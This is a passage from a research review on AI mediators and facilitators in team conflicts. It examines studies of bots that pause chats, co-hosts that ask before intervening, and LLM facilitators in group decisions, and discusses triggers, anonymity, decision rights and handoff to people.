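| 3. Strategy | The mediator's general approach, and any change to the workflow or to who takes part | Educational: clarifies claims and criteria |
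| 4. Stance | The attitude the mediator takes towards the two sides' aims | Integrating: looks for an option that meets both concerns |
| 5. Intervention goals | What the AI's action is meant to achieve | Decision clarity, decision support and guidance, operational guidance, faster access to information |
| 6. Information usability (optional) | Whether people can take in and use the output under pressure | Understandable and actionable |
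| 7. Team and authority (optional) | Who decides, and how the team sees the AI | Human decides; the AI is a team member |

Step 7 records who decides: the AI, a human, both jointly, or "not specified". Analysts may choose one of the first three only if the material states it. The short version of the privacy dispute ends with the AI proposing options and a next step, and doesn't mention who chooses between them. Chen and colleagues took "human decides" from the longer storyline. An analyst with only the short version would have to enter "not specified".

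Even the completed entry is too vague for a company's rules. "Human decides" could mean that a product director makes the final call, a compliance specialist has a veto, or the team takes a majority vote, and the same discussion could end differently under each. A company's version should make the step compulsory and require the entry to name a person or a role that somebody currently holds.

Step 5 distinguishes between structuring the conversation and seeking decision clarity, which could help a company limit an AI facilitator. The AI structures the conversation when it separates the issues and organises turns. Its goal becomes decision clarity when it introduces criteria for choosing, such as risk thresholds in the privacy dispute. If it proposes a threshold that the sales plan clearly exceeds, it has largely decided the dispute, although a person still makes the final choice. A team could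 let the AI separate issues at any time but require both sides to agree before it suggests a standard for judging them.

The taxonomy is less helpful on escalation. It puts escalating a dispute under "bypassing resolution", along with postponing it or isolating the parties, so a careful transfer to a manager who can settle the dispute would get the same label as an attempt to avoid it. Chen and colleagues have also checked only some of the categories for consistent coding, and have not tried the full scheme on a real conflict.

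### Four lenses, and their rules on escalation and handoff

From the ten concepts, Chen and colleagues derived four "design lenses", each covering a set of choices that a team can adjust.

- Moment is about when the AI steps in and how strongly. A team sets its own triggers, such as repeated disagreement or a long silence after a dispute. The AI offers short summaries for people to work from, without delivering a verdict.
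- Meaning is about explanations and wording. The AI tells people when it has reshaped someone's language, shows where its information came from if they ask, and lets them contest what it produces.
- Norm is about fitting the team's habits. The AI starts from a more direct or a more tactful profile, which the team can change. People can see what they have consented to and can opt out.
- Trajectory is about change over time. People can tell the AI to step in less, and it keeps a short log of such adjustments. It also watches for interventions that make things worse.

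The rules on escalation and handoff come under Moment. People keep the authority to escalate, control the handoff, and can easily override the AI during a live discussion. In the privacy dispute, the AI could not tell the director on its own initiative that the team had fallen out. That restriction seems wise, because employees in Qadri and colleagues' interviews reacted badly to private messages about their tone.

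The rule "people control the handoff" doesn't settle what happens when people disagree about whether to hand off. A senior salesperson who is winning the argument has no reason to involve the director, while the compliance specialist might badly want to. If both had to agree, the salesperson could block her. It would be fairer to let either person escalate alone and have the AI tell the other. In a case of bullying, even that notice could be dangerous, so the person affected should be able to go to someone outside the team without the AI announcing it.

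The lenses don't specify who should receive a conflict, what information should go with it or whether the AI stays involved afterwards. Chen and colleagues present them as a source of design ideas rather than evidence that a design works. The suggested triggers need testing. For example, a team may go silent after a dispute because two people settled it privately.

### Spritz: a prototype that pauses the argument

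*Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* gave students a working bot to react to, rather than storyboards, which let people imagine an AI that always understands what is going on. Four groups of three students in Taiwan used the bot, called Spritz, on the group chat service Discord. Each group had 15 minutes to divide ten points between fixing a product's faults, improving its business pitch and testing it with users. The members of each group played a technical specialist, a business specialist and a designer. Their instructions gave them conflicting priorities and a low opinion of each other's priorities.

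Spritz worked in four steps:

1. Once the group had posted ten messages, a language model began to assess the latest ten each time somebody wrote. It gave one score from 0 to 1 for signs that members meant different things by the same term, and another for signs that their goals or values clashed.
2. If either score reached 0.7, Spritz paused the shared discussion. If both did, it dealt with the difference in meaning first.
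3. It questioned members in private channels. For a difference in meaning, it asked how they understood the term. For a clash of goals, it asked about their reasons and what they would find hard to give up.
4. It posted a synthesis of the answers in the group channel, without names.

This happened about twice per session on average. The researchers chose the 0.7 threshold without calibrating it against real disagreements, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean a 70% chance of conflict. The role instructions also guaranteed an argument, so finding tension in these groups is much easier than telling a conflict from a lively brainstorm, which the agent that Qadri and colleagues studied failed to do.

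The students disagreed about whether Spritz stepped in at the right times. The researchers now recommend that such a bot offer help, for example by clarifying a term or setting out competing priorities, and let the team accept, postpone or refuse it. This would give the bot much less authority than the prototype, which stopped the whole group's conversation based on an untested score. It also matches what the workshop participants in Germany and Japan wanted.

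Students liked that Spritz organised scattered messages and explained why members cared about different things. One felt that people would concede more readily if an AI, rather than a teammate, asked them to let something go. Another found that the private questions exposed gaps in her reasoning but also strengthened her own arguments. Private coaching could therefore mean that people return to the channel better able to argue their side but no closer to agreement. The researchers can't tell whether this happened, because they analysed the workshops held after the task, not the chats.

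### Why advice weakened the AI's neutrality

While Spritz summarised, the students saw it as neutral and called it a secretary, a listener or a moderator. When asked what a future version might do, they suggested that it could translate specialist language, give strategic advice or challenge the group with awkward objections. Translating still seemed close to organising what people had said. Advising and challenging worried them more, because the AI would have to judge the options.

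One business student argued that an AI should not count as a team member because it cannot take responsibility for what it says. A technical student expected that deadlocked team members would dismiss the AI's judgement, saying it didn't understand their situation. The researchers attribute both reactions to the AI's lack of a stake in the result. Having nothing to gain makes the AI acceptable as a summariser, but it also won't share the consequences if its advice is wrong.

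A deadlock makes this worse, because almost any useful recommendation will be closer to one side's position. Both sides of the privacy dispute could accept a list of the issues. But if the AI then suggests using data only from customers who agreed to marketing, the sales team would lose part of its audience and could easily object that the AI doesn't have a sales target. The teams that most need a recommendation may be the least willing to accept one from an AI. It would help if the AI gave advice only when both sides asked for it, showed the evidence behind it, and left the decision to a named person if they rejected it.

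### Anonymity among three people

Spritz removed names from its syntheses so that members could raise concerns at less personal risk. This offers little protection in a group of three and none in a dispute between two people. Suppose one member of a group of three fears the screen will go blank in front of investors, and the bot posts the concern without a name. Each of the other two can rule themselves out, so they have a 50% chance of guessing who raised it. In practice they would not need to guess, because the technical specialist's instructions described this fault and everyone knew who was playing that role.

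The researchers don't report testing whether members could tell who had said what. A larger team would make speakers harder to identify only if several people could plausibly hold the same view. If a product team of twelve has one compliance specialist, her colleagues will recognise her doubts about the law immediately. It would be more honest to call such a synthesis "unattributed" and to warn people before they answer that colleagues may recognise them.

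The researchers recommend that members be able to review, revise or withhold the AI's version of their views before the group sees it. This follows from the risks they identify in a synthesis, which can simplify someone's position, misrepresent it or reveal more than they intended. The researchers don't report that the students asked for this. People will say more in private if they know they can check the result. The mediators' rule against passing on private disclosures without consent has the same purpose.

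In small groups, withholding approval can itself be revealing. If the AI questions three people and posts two perspectives, the other members know who held back. The AI could instead post only a question that anyone could have asked, such as whether the legal department has confirmed its advice in writing. The compliance specialist should still approve the question first, because her colleagues may guess what prompted it.

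### Should the AI be neutral?

Many women in male-dominated teams want an AI that does more than treat everyone the same. Duan, Freeman and McNeese interviewed 30 AI professionals, 22 of them women, for *Beyond a Neutral Tool or Teammate* (2026). Almost all the women had often been interrupted. Both men and women described teams ignoring suggestions until a man repeated them.

Participants imagined an AI that would measure who speaks and who interrupts, record who first had an idea, and gently pause a meeting so that someone could finish speaking. One woman thought numbers would help because colleagues deny the pattern. The AI could show that men made up 20% of the room but did 80% of the talking. Duan and colleagues conclude that an AI in such a team is not neutral, because it can change who has power.

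This is mostly compatible with the students' wish for a neutral mediator. The students worried about an AI that favours one answer to the team's question, while the professionals wanted it to correct how the discussion runs. An AI could take no position on the privacy plan and still insist that the compliance specialist gets to finish her sentences. If a colleague later presents her objection as his own, it could point out that she raised it on Tuesday.

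Such interventions do help one side, though, so the sales team might reasonably feel that the AI had sided against it. Professional mediators face a similar problem. Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues interviewed 21 of them for *MedAIting with the Mediators* and identified "leadership without authority" as a central challenge. An AI teammate is best protected if the team agrees on its speaking rules before a dispute, when nobody knows whom the rules will help. That works for a rule such as "let people finish", which applies to everyone.

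It works less well for an AI that looks specifically for sexism. Interruption counts can show a pattern over many meetings, but not why a particular man interrupted a particular woman. If the AI announces a motive, it accuses him in front of the team. Several men in the study wanted the company to present the AI as a tool for the whole team, and one would have tied it to engineering principles rather than gender equity. As a compromise, Duan and colleagues propose measuring gendered patterns but presenting the results as support for everyone's participation. This would be acceptable only if the team knew that the AI was counting by gender, because both men and women demanded transparency.

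Interviewees also disagreed about timing. One man thought a live correction would embarrass both the interrupter and the person interrupted, and others preferred a summary after the meeting. Two women doubted that a summary would achieve much. One said that men who could reflect on their behaviour would not be interrupting. The other said that by the time a summary arrived, her colleagues would already see her as the quiet one with no opinion.

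Duan and colleagues suggest matching the response to how serious the problem is and how certain the AI can be. The AI would include minor imbalances in a later summary. If the same person were repeatedly interrupted, it would first privately prompt the person interrupting or the facilitator, and then, if necessary, give the group an unobtrusive cue. The team would agree on these steps in advance. By default, the team would see only group-level figures, and details about individuals would be kept private or shown to the facilitator.

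This is the most specific escalation procedure in any of these studies, but it ends with the facilitator. Duan and colleagues do argue that a company must state who receives the AI's findings, whether the team, the facilitator, the personnel department or nobody else. Who receives them matters as much as what the AI measures, because interviewees who supported monitoring feared that managers would use it to rank or punish people. One compared the possible result to Big Brother.

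The interviews are good evidence that a strictly passive AI would disappoint some of the people who most need help in a conflict. They are weaker evidence of what men would tolerate, because only seven men took part. All seven worked in industry, while 16 of the 22 women worked in academic research.

### When the conversation counts towards an evaluation

Fear of being judged can affect how people feel while talking to an AI, as well as what they tell an interviewer. In 2025, Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Explore How AI Can Strengthen, Not Replace, Human Collaboration* reported that people felt more vulnerable when they thought an AI was evaluating them, but relatively secure with a human partner, even when they thought someone might judge their comments. Allen Brown, a doctoral student who studies this, suggests that when two people talk, both take a risk.

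Brown's (2025) dissertation proposal, *Psychological Safety in the Age of Generative AI*, describes two preregistered experiments that make the finding more precise. Participants worked with either a human or an AI partner, and Brown measured their psychological safety, the belief that it is safe to take risks such as admitting a mistake. Participants felt equally safe with either partner when they were not being evaluated, but when their conversation counted towards an evaluation, only those working with the AI felt less safe. Brown attributes this to a reduced sense of autonomy, because an intervention that affirmed people's autonomy removed the difference.

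Brown does not give the size of the drop, and the participants were not in a conflict. The experiments still support a clear rule, because they compared conditions directly instead of asking people to predict their feelings. What colleagues tell an AI during a dispute should not be used in their appraisals, and the company should tell them so beforehand. An employer could misapply Brown's remedy by sending a reassuring message that makes people feel free to speak, while keeping every word for their next review. People need an actual right to refuse the conversation or keep it out of their file.

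### What people say before they have used one

Resistance also depends on the task. *Using AI in My Disputes?*, Choi's 2025 study of potential mediation clients, combined 12 interviews with a survey of 152 people. Participants were more willing to accept AI for preparation than during a session. Their acceptance depended on the task, when it came in the process, how well they expected AI to do it, and whether they trusted the mediator to use AI responsibly. Chen and colleagues, drawing on the same study, add that people were more open to AI for documentation and most resistant to it at emotionally sensitive moments.

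This suggests that an AI teammate should help the compliance specialist organise her points beforehand, write up the decision afterwards, and stay quiet in between unless someone asks. But Choi asked about human mediators who use AI, and a team with an AI teammate may have no human mediator to trust. A dispute in a chat channel also has no clear beginning or end, so one member can still be preparing in a thread where another is already in the heated part of the argument.

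People's first opinions may not last, either. *Mediating under the Shadow of AI* (2025) reports a web experiment with 1,000 participants on mediation attached to a court. The AI's work was partly procedural, as a chatbot mediator, and partly substantive, as the source of a settlement proposal. Participants were sceptical at first, but much less so after going through the process and reading the proposal. If workers react the same way, companies that follow early surveys will restrict their agents too much. But experience can also make people warier, as it did for some of Qadri and colleagues' interviewees.

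We can't tell from stated preferences which of these reactions a particular team will have, or whether an intervention people approve of would improve the outcome. Someone who calmly agrees that an AI may pause an argument might be furious when it pauses theirs. The ideation sessions on AI agents for meetings in Houtti and colleagues' *Observe, Ask, Intervene* (2025) have the same limitation. Preferences also don't show whose wishes should prevail when a man finds a live correction humiliating and the woman he interrupted finds a later summary useless. The company has to make that choice, ideally with both of them present.

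The workshops were also poorly suited to finding out what people want when the AI fails. All three stories that Chen and colleagues tell at length end with the tension easing after the AI steps in, so nobody needs to take over. Researchers could learn more about handoff by giving groups a story in which the AI has summarised both sides, proposed its options and been ignored. They could then ask the groups who should handle the conflict next and what that person should be told.

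## Experiments in which a robot or AI steps into a live conflict

Some researchers have staged arguments and had a machine intervene, to see what people do rather than what they say they want. These experiments are most useful for studying triggers, because they record what happened just after the machine stepped in. They provide a little evidence about information, since the designers had to choose what the machine could see. They barely test decision rights, because people kept the final choice, and they can't test handoffs, because no person took over from the machine.

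### A robot that responds to an attack

Early studies used robots. Jung, Martelaro and Hinds (2015), in *Using Robots to Moderate Team Conflict*, gave 57 teams, with 114 participants in all, a problem to solve together. During the task a confederate, someone secretly working for the researchers, attacked either a person or the work. In some teams the robot tried to repair the damage, and in others it let the attack pass. The repair made people more aware that someone had broken a norm, according to Weisswange, Javed and colleagues (2023), in *What Could a Social Mediator Robot Do?*

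Suppose the salesperson in the privacy dispute writes that the compliance specialist enjoys blocking everything, and the AI replies that this was a personal remark. Colleagues who had skimmed past the remark will now notice it. The specialist may be glad that she didn't have to object herself. But if the remark was only a clumsy joke, the AI's reply could turn it into an incident that the whole team has to discuss.

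The finding also makes it harder to judge an AI teammate by surveys. If people report more conflict after the company installs one, the AI may have caused arguments, or people may have stopped overlooking conflict that was already there. Asking only how much conflict there is won't distinguish the two, so it would help to also ask whether people now find it easier to raise a problem.

A later robot study had more encouraging results, but it is weaker evidence about AI teammates because a person operated the robot remotely. Weisswange and colleagues describe the experiment, in which Druckman and colleagues compared a robot, a human and a screen-based system as mediators in a meeting about splitting up a company. The robot improved the number and type of agreements and left participants more satisfied with the outcome. This suggests that a mediator's physical form matters, which is of little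 use to a company whose agent works in a chat channel and makes its own judgements.

### A language model in an angry dispute

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* tested an AI that made its own judgements. In the experiment, 164 people each played an online seller whose customer says the wrong basketball jersey arrived. The seller thinks the customer misread the listing, and each has posted a bad review of the other. They argue over a refund, the two reviews and apologies. The language model GPT-4o played every buyer, because real buyers often stay too calm to need a mediator. An AI mediated 55 of the disputes, a human mediated 50, and 59 had no mediator. The human mediators were novices recruited online, so the experiment does not compare AI with professionals.

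After each message from a disputant, a small language model rated the case for stepping in from one to ten, and if the rating was above seven, a larger model wrote a message. The instructions listed personal attacks, deadlock, misunderstanding, impossible demands and direct requests for help as reasons to intervene. The mediator was also supposed to let the parties settle the matter themselves if possible. Even so, the AI stepped in about seven times per dispute, and the novices about six. That would be a lot in a team channel, given the complaints about Team Agent's interruptions.

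Sellers and buyers failed to agree in 47% of disputes with an AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human mediator. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance, so it is unclear whether the AI helped settle more disputes. Reliably detecting a true gap of seven percentage points would take roughly 800 disputes per condition.

The results for emotion look better. Another language model scored the emotions in each message, with the scores adding up to one. For example, an angry refusal to give any refund, typed in capitals, got 0.9 for anger. The sellers' average score for negative emotion fell from 0.24 before the AI's messages to 0.18 after them. It did not fall significantly after the human mediators' messages, or in the unmediated disputes at the points where the AI would have stepped in. The comparison with unmediated disputes is valuable because people often calm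 down by themselves after an outburst.

But the score for negative emotion combined anger, fear and sadness, and only the anger score was reasonably accurate. When people labelled 50 of the sellers' messages, their ratings correlated moderately with the model's for anger (0.58) but hardly at all for sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03). For anger alone, the difference between the conditions was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The AI probably calmed the sellers somewhat, but the evidence is weaker than the combined score suggests.

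A calmer discussion may not always be better, either. The same paper cites a survey by Douglas and Coburn in which most professional mediators encouraged people to express emotion freely. If the compliance specialist is furious because the sales team has ignored her three times, a polite thread could hide that from the director.

### Better deals, but for whom?

The AI and the novices differed most clearly in what they suggested. The AI proposed a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to step in, compared with 7% for the novices. It tended to offer complete deals, such as returning the jersey for a full refund, with the buyer paying postage and both sides updating their reviews. The novices were more likely to say that both sides would have to compromise.

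Packages help most when the two sides care about different things. To measure this, the researchers had each seller divide 100 points among the issues and gave the buyer a fixed division. They then calculated the dispute's integrative potential, the scope for a deal that benefits both sides:

IP = 1 − (b · s) / (|b| |s|)

Here b and s are the lists of points for the buyer and the seller. The fraction measures how similar their priorities are. IP is 0 if the priorities are identical and would reach 1 if the two sides cared about entirely different issues.

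The buyer always gave 57 points to getting a refund and 14 to keeping its bad review online. A seller might give 80 points to removing that review and 20 to refusing the refund. If the buyer then gets a full refund and removes the review, the buyer scores 57 and the seller 80, for a total of 137. If there is no refund and the review stays, they score 14 and 20, for a total of 34.

The AI's advantage over the novices grew with integrative potential. The increase was statistically significant for the sellers' own points (p = 0.04) and just short of significance for the combined total (p = 0.056). The researchers suggest that the trade-off proposals may explain this, but they did not test that separately, for example by running an AI that could only ask questions.

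The combined total also includes only what the two disputants want. Removing an accurate bad review counts as a gain for the seller, although future customers lose a warning. The same problem could arise in the privacy dispute. The AI might offer the sales team some of the data and the compliance side an annual audit, and both might accept, while the customers whose data is at stake have no say. If the plan is illegal, a compromise that carries out half of it is illegal too, so the legal department should say which options are allowed before the AI proposes any trades.

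In the experiment, both the AI and the human mediators could see how each side had divided its points. A workplace AI would usually have to ask people about their priorities. Any rule against hinting at their private answers would have to cover the AI's proposals as well as its questions, because a well-chosen trade can reveal what someone cares about most.

Priorities also shift during an argument. When sellers ranked the issues again afterwards, their new rankings correlated only moderately with the old ones (0.58). An AI that relies on what people told it privately before the argument may therefore propose a trade they no longer want.

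### Consent and turns in a group

The seller and buyer took strict turns, and there were only two of them. In a team, several people may share a view, others may be undecided, and some may want the AI to stay out.

Chen and colleagues describe MediationBot, a system for privacy conflicts among more than two people who have an interest in the same information, such as a group photo that one of them wants to post. It collects consent, organises turn-taking and proposes compromises. Chen and colleagues present it as an example design and report no evaluation with people.

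Each step would need more detail before a company could copy it. Agreeing to let an AI mediate is different from agreeing to the use of the disputed information, so the AI should ask about each separately. Giving each person one turn is also less fair if five people support the campaign and one opposes it, because the majority speaks five times as often. Giving each position equal time would protect the specialist better, though anyone with a third view would also need time.

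Spritz, the bot that paused students' arguments, is closer to an AI teammate because it ran in a live group chat. But all four groups used it, so there is no way to tell how their arguments would have gone without it.

*Exploring Disagreement as a Dialogue Policy* proposes a more useful comparison between two AIs in a short group task. One would step in when members disagree, and the other would step in based on the number of turns taken. If the first did no better, a company could use the simpler turn-based rule and avoid having software judge whether its employees are disagreeing.

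### When an intervention makes the conflict more salient

Jung and colleagues' robot made people more aware of a violation, while the AI mediator's messages were followed by less negative emotion. These results are compatible, because someone can calm down and still know that a colleague insulted them. The robot responded to an attack, whereas the AI often suggested a way to resolve the dispute. Neither experiment compared these two approaches in the same conflict, so it is unclear which would work better after a personal remark.

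Robot designers have suggested several ways for robots to avoid making a conflict worse. Weisswange and colleagues studied what human mediators did in 25 videos of groups, some from films. Early in a conflict, it was sometimes enough to point out an aggressive act, suggest a break or bring in someone with more information. In some cases the mediator let the conflict run and only kept bystanders out, then arranged a debriefing, which improved relations in the group.

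Those videos are a source of ideas rather than evidence, since the researchers picked them by their own judgement. But keeping bystanders out suits a chat channel, where an AI could offer the two people a separate thread without announcing that they are in conflict. Weisswange and colleagues say the best time to intervene is an open question, partly because people may resolve some conflicts better on their own.

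A mediator can also talk to people separately before they meet. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, 20 students talked to an AI mediator and 18 to a human one for eight to ten minutes to prepare for a roommate conflict about chores, guests and quiet hours. Surveys before and after measured attitudes including trust in the mediator and readiness to understand the other person. The surveys show whether people feel prepared, which may not predict how they behave if the other person starts shouting.

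Private contact also has a drawback, since Team Agent's private messages about tone shocked several employees. A sensible default would be for the AI to help people privately when they ask and limit its public messages to the unresolved work question. For example, it could write "we still need an answer from the legal department" without mentioning the insult. This default would be wrong for threats or harassment, where staying silent mainly protects the person responsible.

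### When an intervention removes useful dissent

A calmer team can also make a worse decision. If the AI persuades the compliance specialist to accept a compromise before anyone has checked her objection, the conversation will look like a success even if she was right, and the team may not learn of the mistake until a regulator finds it.

*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that some conflict can improve a group's results by preventing groupthink, in which members agree too easily and stop examining alternatives. Some designers have therefore built AI agents that disagree on purpose. The paper describes an earlier experiment in which a language model acted as devil's advocate while teams predicted risks. Under the right conditions, the model improved the teams' decisions, and they examined information more carefully without getting off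 topic.

Researchers could check the answers to those tasks. The privacy dispute includes at least one question with a checkable answer, whether the law allows the plan, and an AI that challenges the team's assumptions could help with it. The question of how much customer trust to risk has no such answer, and more objections might just prolong that discussion.

In an experiment with groups of learners, *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) compared a contrarian AI with a supportive one. In 38.2% of groups with the contrarian AI, someone proposed an idea, someone challenged it, and the group then integrated the two. This sequence occurred in 12.1% of groups with the supportive AI and 13.3% of control groups.

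The contrarian AI clearly encouraged this kind of exchange. The supportive AI barely reduced it compared with the control groups, which weakens the argument that a friendly AI necessarily suppresses dissent. But groups with the supportive AI more often agreed with an idea and integrated it without a challenge. This happened in 45.5% of those groups and 20.0% of control groups. It also happened in 38.2% of groups with the contrarian AI, so an AI that argues does not stop groups from also agreeing quickly.

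These sequences describe how people talk, but a group can challenge an idea and still choose badly. The groups were also not in conflict when the AI arrived. A product team that is already arguing has enough dissent, so its AI mainly needs to keep objections from being forgotten. It could keep the specialist's objection on the list of open questions until someone answers it, even after she stops repeating it.

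As *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* points out, using an AI as the dissenter has the social advantage that no colleague has to play the part. A junior employee may be relieved that the AI asked the awkward question. But the team may find it easier to dismiss a real objection if it resembles something the AI says in every meeting.

### Few experiments vary the AI's authority

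The experiments mostly varied things other than how much power the AI had. They therefore rarely show how AIs with different powers handle the same conflict, which a company would want to know when deciding how much power to give its agent.

| Study | People in conflict | What the machine could do | What differed between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | Teams with a confederate who attacked a person or the work | Try to repair the damage | The kind of attack, and whether the robot responded |
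| *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* | Sellers arguing with an AI buyer | Ask, structure and recommend | AI, human or no mediator |
| *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* | Students with conflicting roles | Pause the chat, question members and post a synthesis | Nothing, since every group used the same bot |
| *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human-AI Collaboration* | Groups of learners, not in a staged dispute | Support or challenge ideas | A supportive AI, a contrarian AI or neither |

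Spritz had the most control over the process, but no group used a version that could only suggest a pause, so the study can't show whether that control helped. The AI mediator in the jersey dispute could recommend a settlement but not impose one, so its results are not evidence for or against letting an AI decide.

Researchers could repeat Conlon and colleagues' experiment on the power to impose a settlement, with an AI as the third party. This would show whether people reveal less, argue harder or settle sooner when they know the AI can overrule them. The experiment would also need a version in which a named manager decides after reading the AI's summary, since many companies are likely to choose that arrangement.

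### What strangers cannot show about colleagues

Weisswange and colleagues criticise many robot studies for having strangers make artificial decisions and for measuring the group's output rather than its relationships. They call for research with established groups and for measures of long-term effects. Both would matter a great deal for an AI teammate, because people on a team have to keep working together after an argument.

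The meaning of a message depends on the history between the people involved. "Let's check with legal again" is harmless between strangers, but it may sound like a threat to a salesperson whose last two campaigns were blocked by the legal department. An AI with access to old threads could notice that history, but reading them would also bring up matters that both people had agreed to leave alone. Staged disputes can't show whether the AI should read old threads, because the participants have no earlier quarrels.

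Participants in the jersey dispute could also walk away, though a seller who did so lost a bonus of up to $3. More than half of the disputes ended without a deal, compared with about one in five in the original version of the exercise, which had no mediators. The AI buyer may have been harder to deal with than most people, which is another reason to doubt that the exact figures would hold between two humans. Colleagues who fail to agree still have to share a project, so they may try harder to settle, or one of them may give in and resent it for months. The experiment ended too soon to show whether a deal left that kind of resentment.

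*Robot can reduce superior's dominance in group discussions with human social hierarchy* (2025) reports the effect described in its title. The result is hopeful for junior staff, but a discussion is a milder test than a dispute in which the superior has something to lose. A manager who talks less in a meeting also still has power over junior employees, such as by writing their appraisals.

Job security is the hardest condition to reproduce in an experiment. Participants can go home after a robot reproaches them for a rude remark, but employees may wonder whether the company has kept a record, who can read it, and whether it will come up in the next round of redundancies. That fear could make people politer without resolving the conflict, and the AI would still score well on a measure of emotion in their messages. Weisswange and colleagues recommend measuring how mediation affects people outside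 the dispute. Other members of the channel, after seeing one public correction, may take their own disagreements somewhere the AI can't read them.

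## Experiments with AI facilitators that guide discussion but do not decide

Many companies will want an AI teammate to guide a discussion but leave the decision to people, which gives the AI process control without decision control. Several research teams have tested such facilitators in live groups, some in large randomised experiments. Their results are the best available evidence on decision rights, because they show whether people who formally keep a decision really control it. The experiments also compare different triggers, and private messages with public ones, but none tested a handoff.

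Most of these groups were not in conflict. They chose a job candidate, ranked survival equipment or solved puzzles, and everyone gained if the group did well. In the privacy dispute, the sales team and the compliance specialist want different things, so a method that helped these groups could fail or do harm there.

### Asking before stepping in

A quiet person in a meeting may feel shut out or may simply have nothing to add, and an AI can't reliably tell which. Houtti, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Observe, Ask, Intervene*, built a "virtual co-host" for video meetings that asks before it acts. It worked in three steps:

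1. Observe: the co-host recorded how long each person spoke. After eight minutes, it moved to the next step if anyone except the host had spoken more than twice the average or less than half of it. Halfway through the meeting, it moved on regardless.
2. Ask: it privately questioned everyone whose speaking time was below average. Did they feel able to express themselves and contradict others? Had another member's behaviour held them back? Did they have any feedback to pass to the host anonymously? If someone didn't reply, the co-host did nothing.
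3. Intervene: if anyone felt unable to speak up, it privately sent the host some advice and a chart of speaking times. If anyone felt held back by another member, it also messaged the person who had spoken most.

In the experiment, 68 people in 12 groups ranked 15 items by how useful they would be on a lifeboat. The co-host joined seven of the groups. Almost everyone interviewed afterwards preferred an AI that asks first. They still preferred it when the researchers told them to assume the AI could read their feelings perfectly, because they wanted to keep control. Better detection of tension would therefore not remove the reason to ask.

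The questions were only a small burden. Of the 17 people who received them, four found the co-host distracting and 14 answered at least one question. But only seven answered all three, and only one of those seven wrote any feedback for the host. Yes-or-no questions seem to be about the most people will answer during a meeting. Even those interrupt someone, so a designer also has to work out when an answer is worth the interruption.

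A single negative answer was enough to trigger an intervention. In the privacy dispute, the compliance specialist could get help without the sales team's agreement, and nobody could veto it. This handles the problem of whose approval counts well, but the co-host told people it would step in without telling them what it would do. At work, the host may also be the specialist's manager, and one participant warned that a boss who dislikes someone could use the speaking times against them. The AI should say what it will share, and with whom, before anyone answers.

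The rule that no reply means no action also needs care in a conflict. A junior employee may ignore the question because she is content, busy or afraid. The AI shouldn't act on her silence or tell a manager that nobody raised a concern.

### Why the criticism changed so little

In the first five meetings with the co-host, people's answers triggered criticism only twice, and one of those was caused by a typing error. To learn how people react to the criticism, Houtti and colleagues triggered it by hand in two more groups, regardless of what the quiet members had answered, so some hosts may have heard about a problem that did not exist.

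The hosts read at least part of the feedback but didn't feel they had to change anything. One host did 68.7% of the talking in a meeting that lasted about 13 minutes, compared with a median of 28. This host reasoned that a quiet member with something to say would have said it. Two of the three people identified as talking too much missed every message. The third saw the messages but decided they were already being fair, while a quieter member of the same meeting was frustrated by how little time there was for discussion. The third person's case matters most because the criticism was accurate and still did not persuade them, but it is only one case.

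Houtti and colleagues think an AI exerts too little social pressure to make people accept unwelcome feedback. They suggest warning people that private feedback will become public if they ignore it, or making clear that the feedback comes from a colleague. Both would be risky in a conflict, because the first lets the AI punish people by embarrassing them and the second could expose the person who complained. A team could avoid criticising anyone by agreeing in advance that each side speaks before the discussion moves on, and having the AI follow that rule.

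Groups with the co-host rated their communication higher and felt that differences in status mattered less, although most members never received any criticism. The researchers suspect that the AI's presence, and perhaps its questions, made people feel better about the meeting without changing how anyone behaved. A company that judges its AI teammate by a satisfaction survey could easily conclude that the AI had improved how people work together when it had only improved how they felt.

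### A facilitator that doesn't know the answer

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, reported a much larger benefit. They used a hidden-profile task, in which a group has all the facts it needs but no single member does. Groups often fail such tasks because they keep discussing what everyone already knows.

The experiment had 414 participants in 138 groups of three. Each group chose between three candidates for a professorship, and the right choice was the candidate with the most "exceptional" ratings. Each candidate had ten ratings. Everyone saw the same four, and each member also saw two that the other members did not. Candidate A had four exceptional ratings and the other two candidates had three each, but everyone saw only one of A's four. Before the discussion, one member's information favoured A, another's favoured B and the third's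 favoured C.

The facilitator could summarise the discussion, nudge a quiet member, or play devil's advocate when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. After new messages arrived, a language model scored how helpful each action would be, from 0 to 100. If the highest score was above 70, the model wrote a message for the top-scoring action. If someone posted in the meantime, the system discarded the model's message and scored the actions again.

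Spritz, the bot that paused students' arguments, used a similar cut-off. Córdova and colleagues tried their cut-off on pilot conversations to check that the facilitator spoke neither too much nor too little, but they acknowledge it still needs proper validation.

Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) unanimously chose the right candidate, compared with 26 of 46 (56.5%) with one, whether the facilitator wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. The true effect could be considerably smaller or larger, since the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.15 to 6.28 (1 means no effect).

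The facilitator had no access to the candidates' ratings, so it couldn't lead the group straight to the right answer. This is encouraging for a company that wants to keep sensitive information away from its AI. But the facilitator had more information than a workplace AI usually would. Its instructions named the private attributes that members held, so the public version could direct questions about teaching or funding to the right person. Its summaries also counted each candidate's exceptional ratings, which was the rule for choosing between them. In the privacy dispute, nobody can tell the AI in advance that one engineer knows how to anonymise the data, and the team has no agreed rule for counting the arguments.

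Some of the gain may also have come from getting people to agree. Groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously, and only a unanimous vote could count as correct. Groups whose members received private messages did not share significantly more private facts about the right candidate, but they succeeded just as often as groups with public messages. Turning partial knowledge into a shared vote is useful in a hiring task with a right answer, but in a dispute a unanimous vote could mean that the compliance specialist gave up.

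### Private or public messages

Groups were equally accurate with public and private facilitation, but the two changed the discussion in different ways. Groups with public messages revealed more private facts about the right candidate than groups with no facilitator (2.3 out of six, compared with 1.7). Groups with private messages spent less time repeating what everyone knew.

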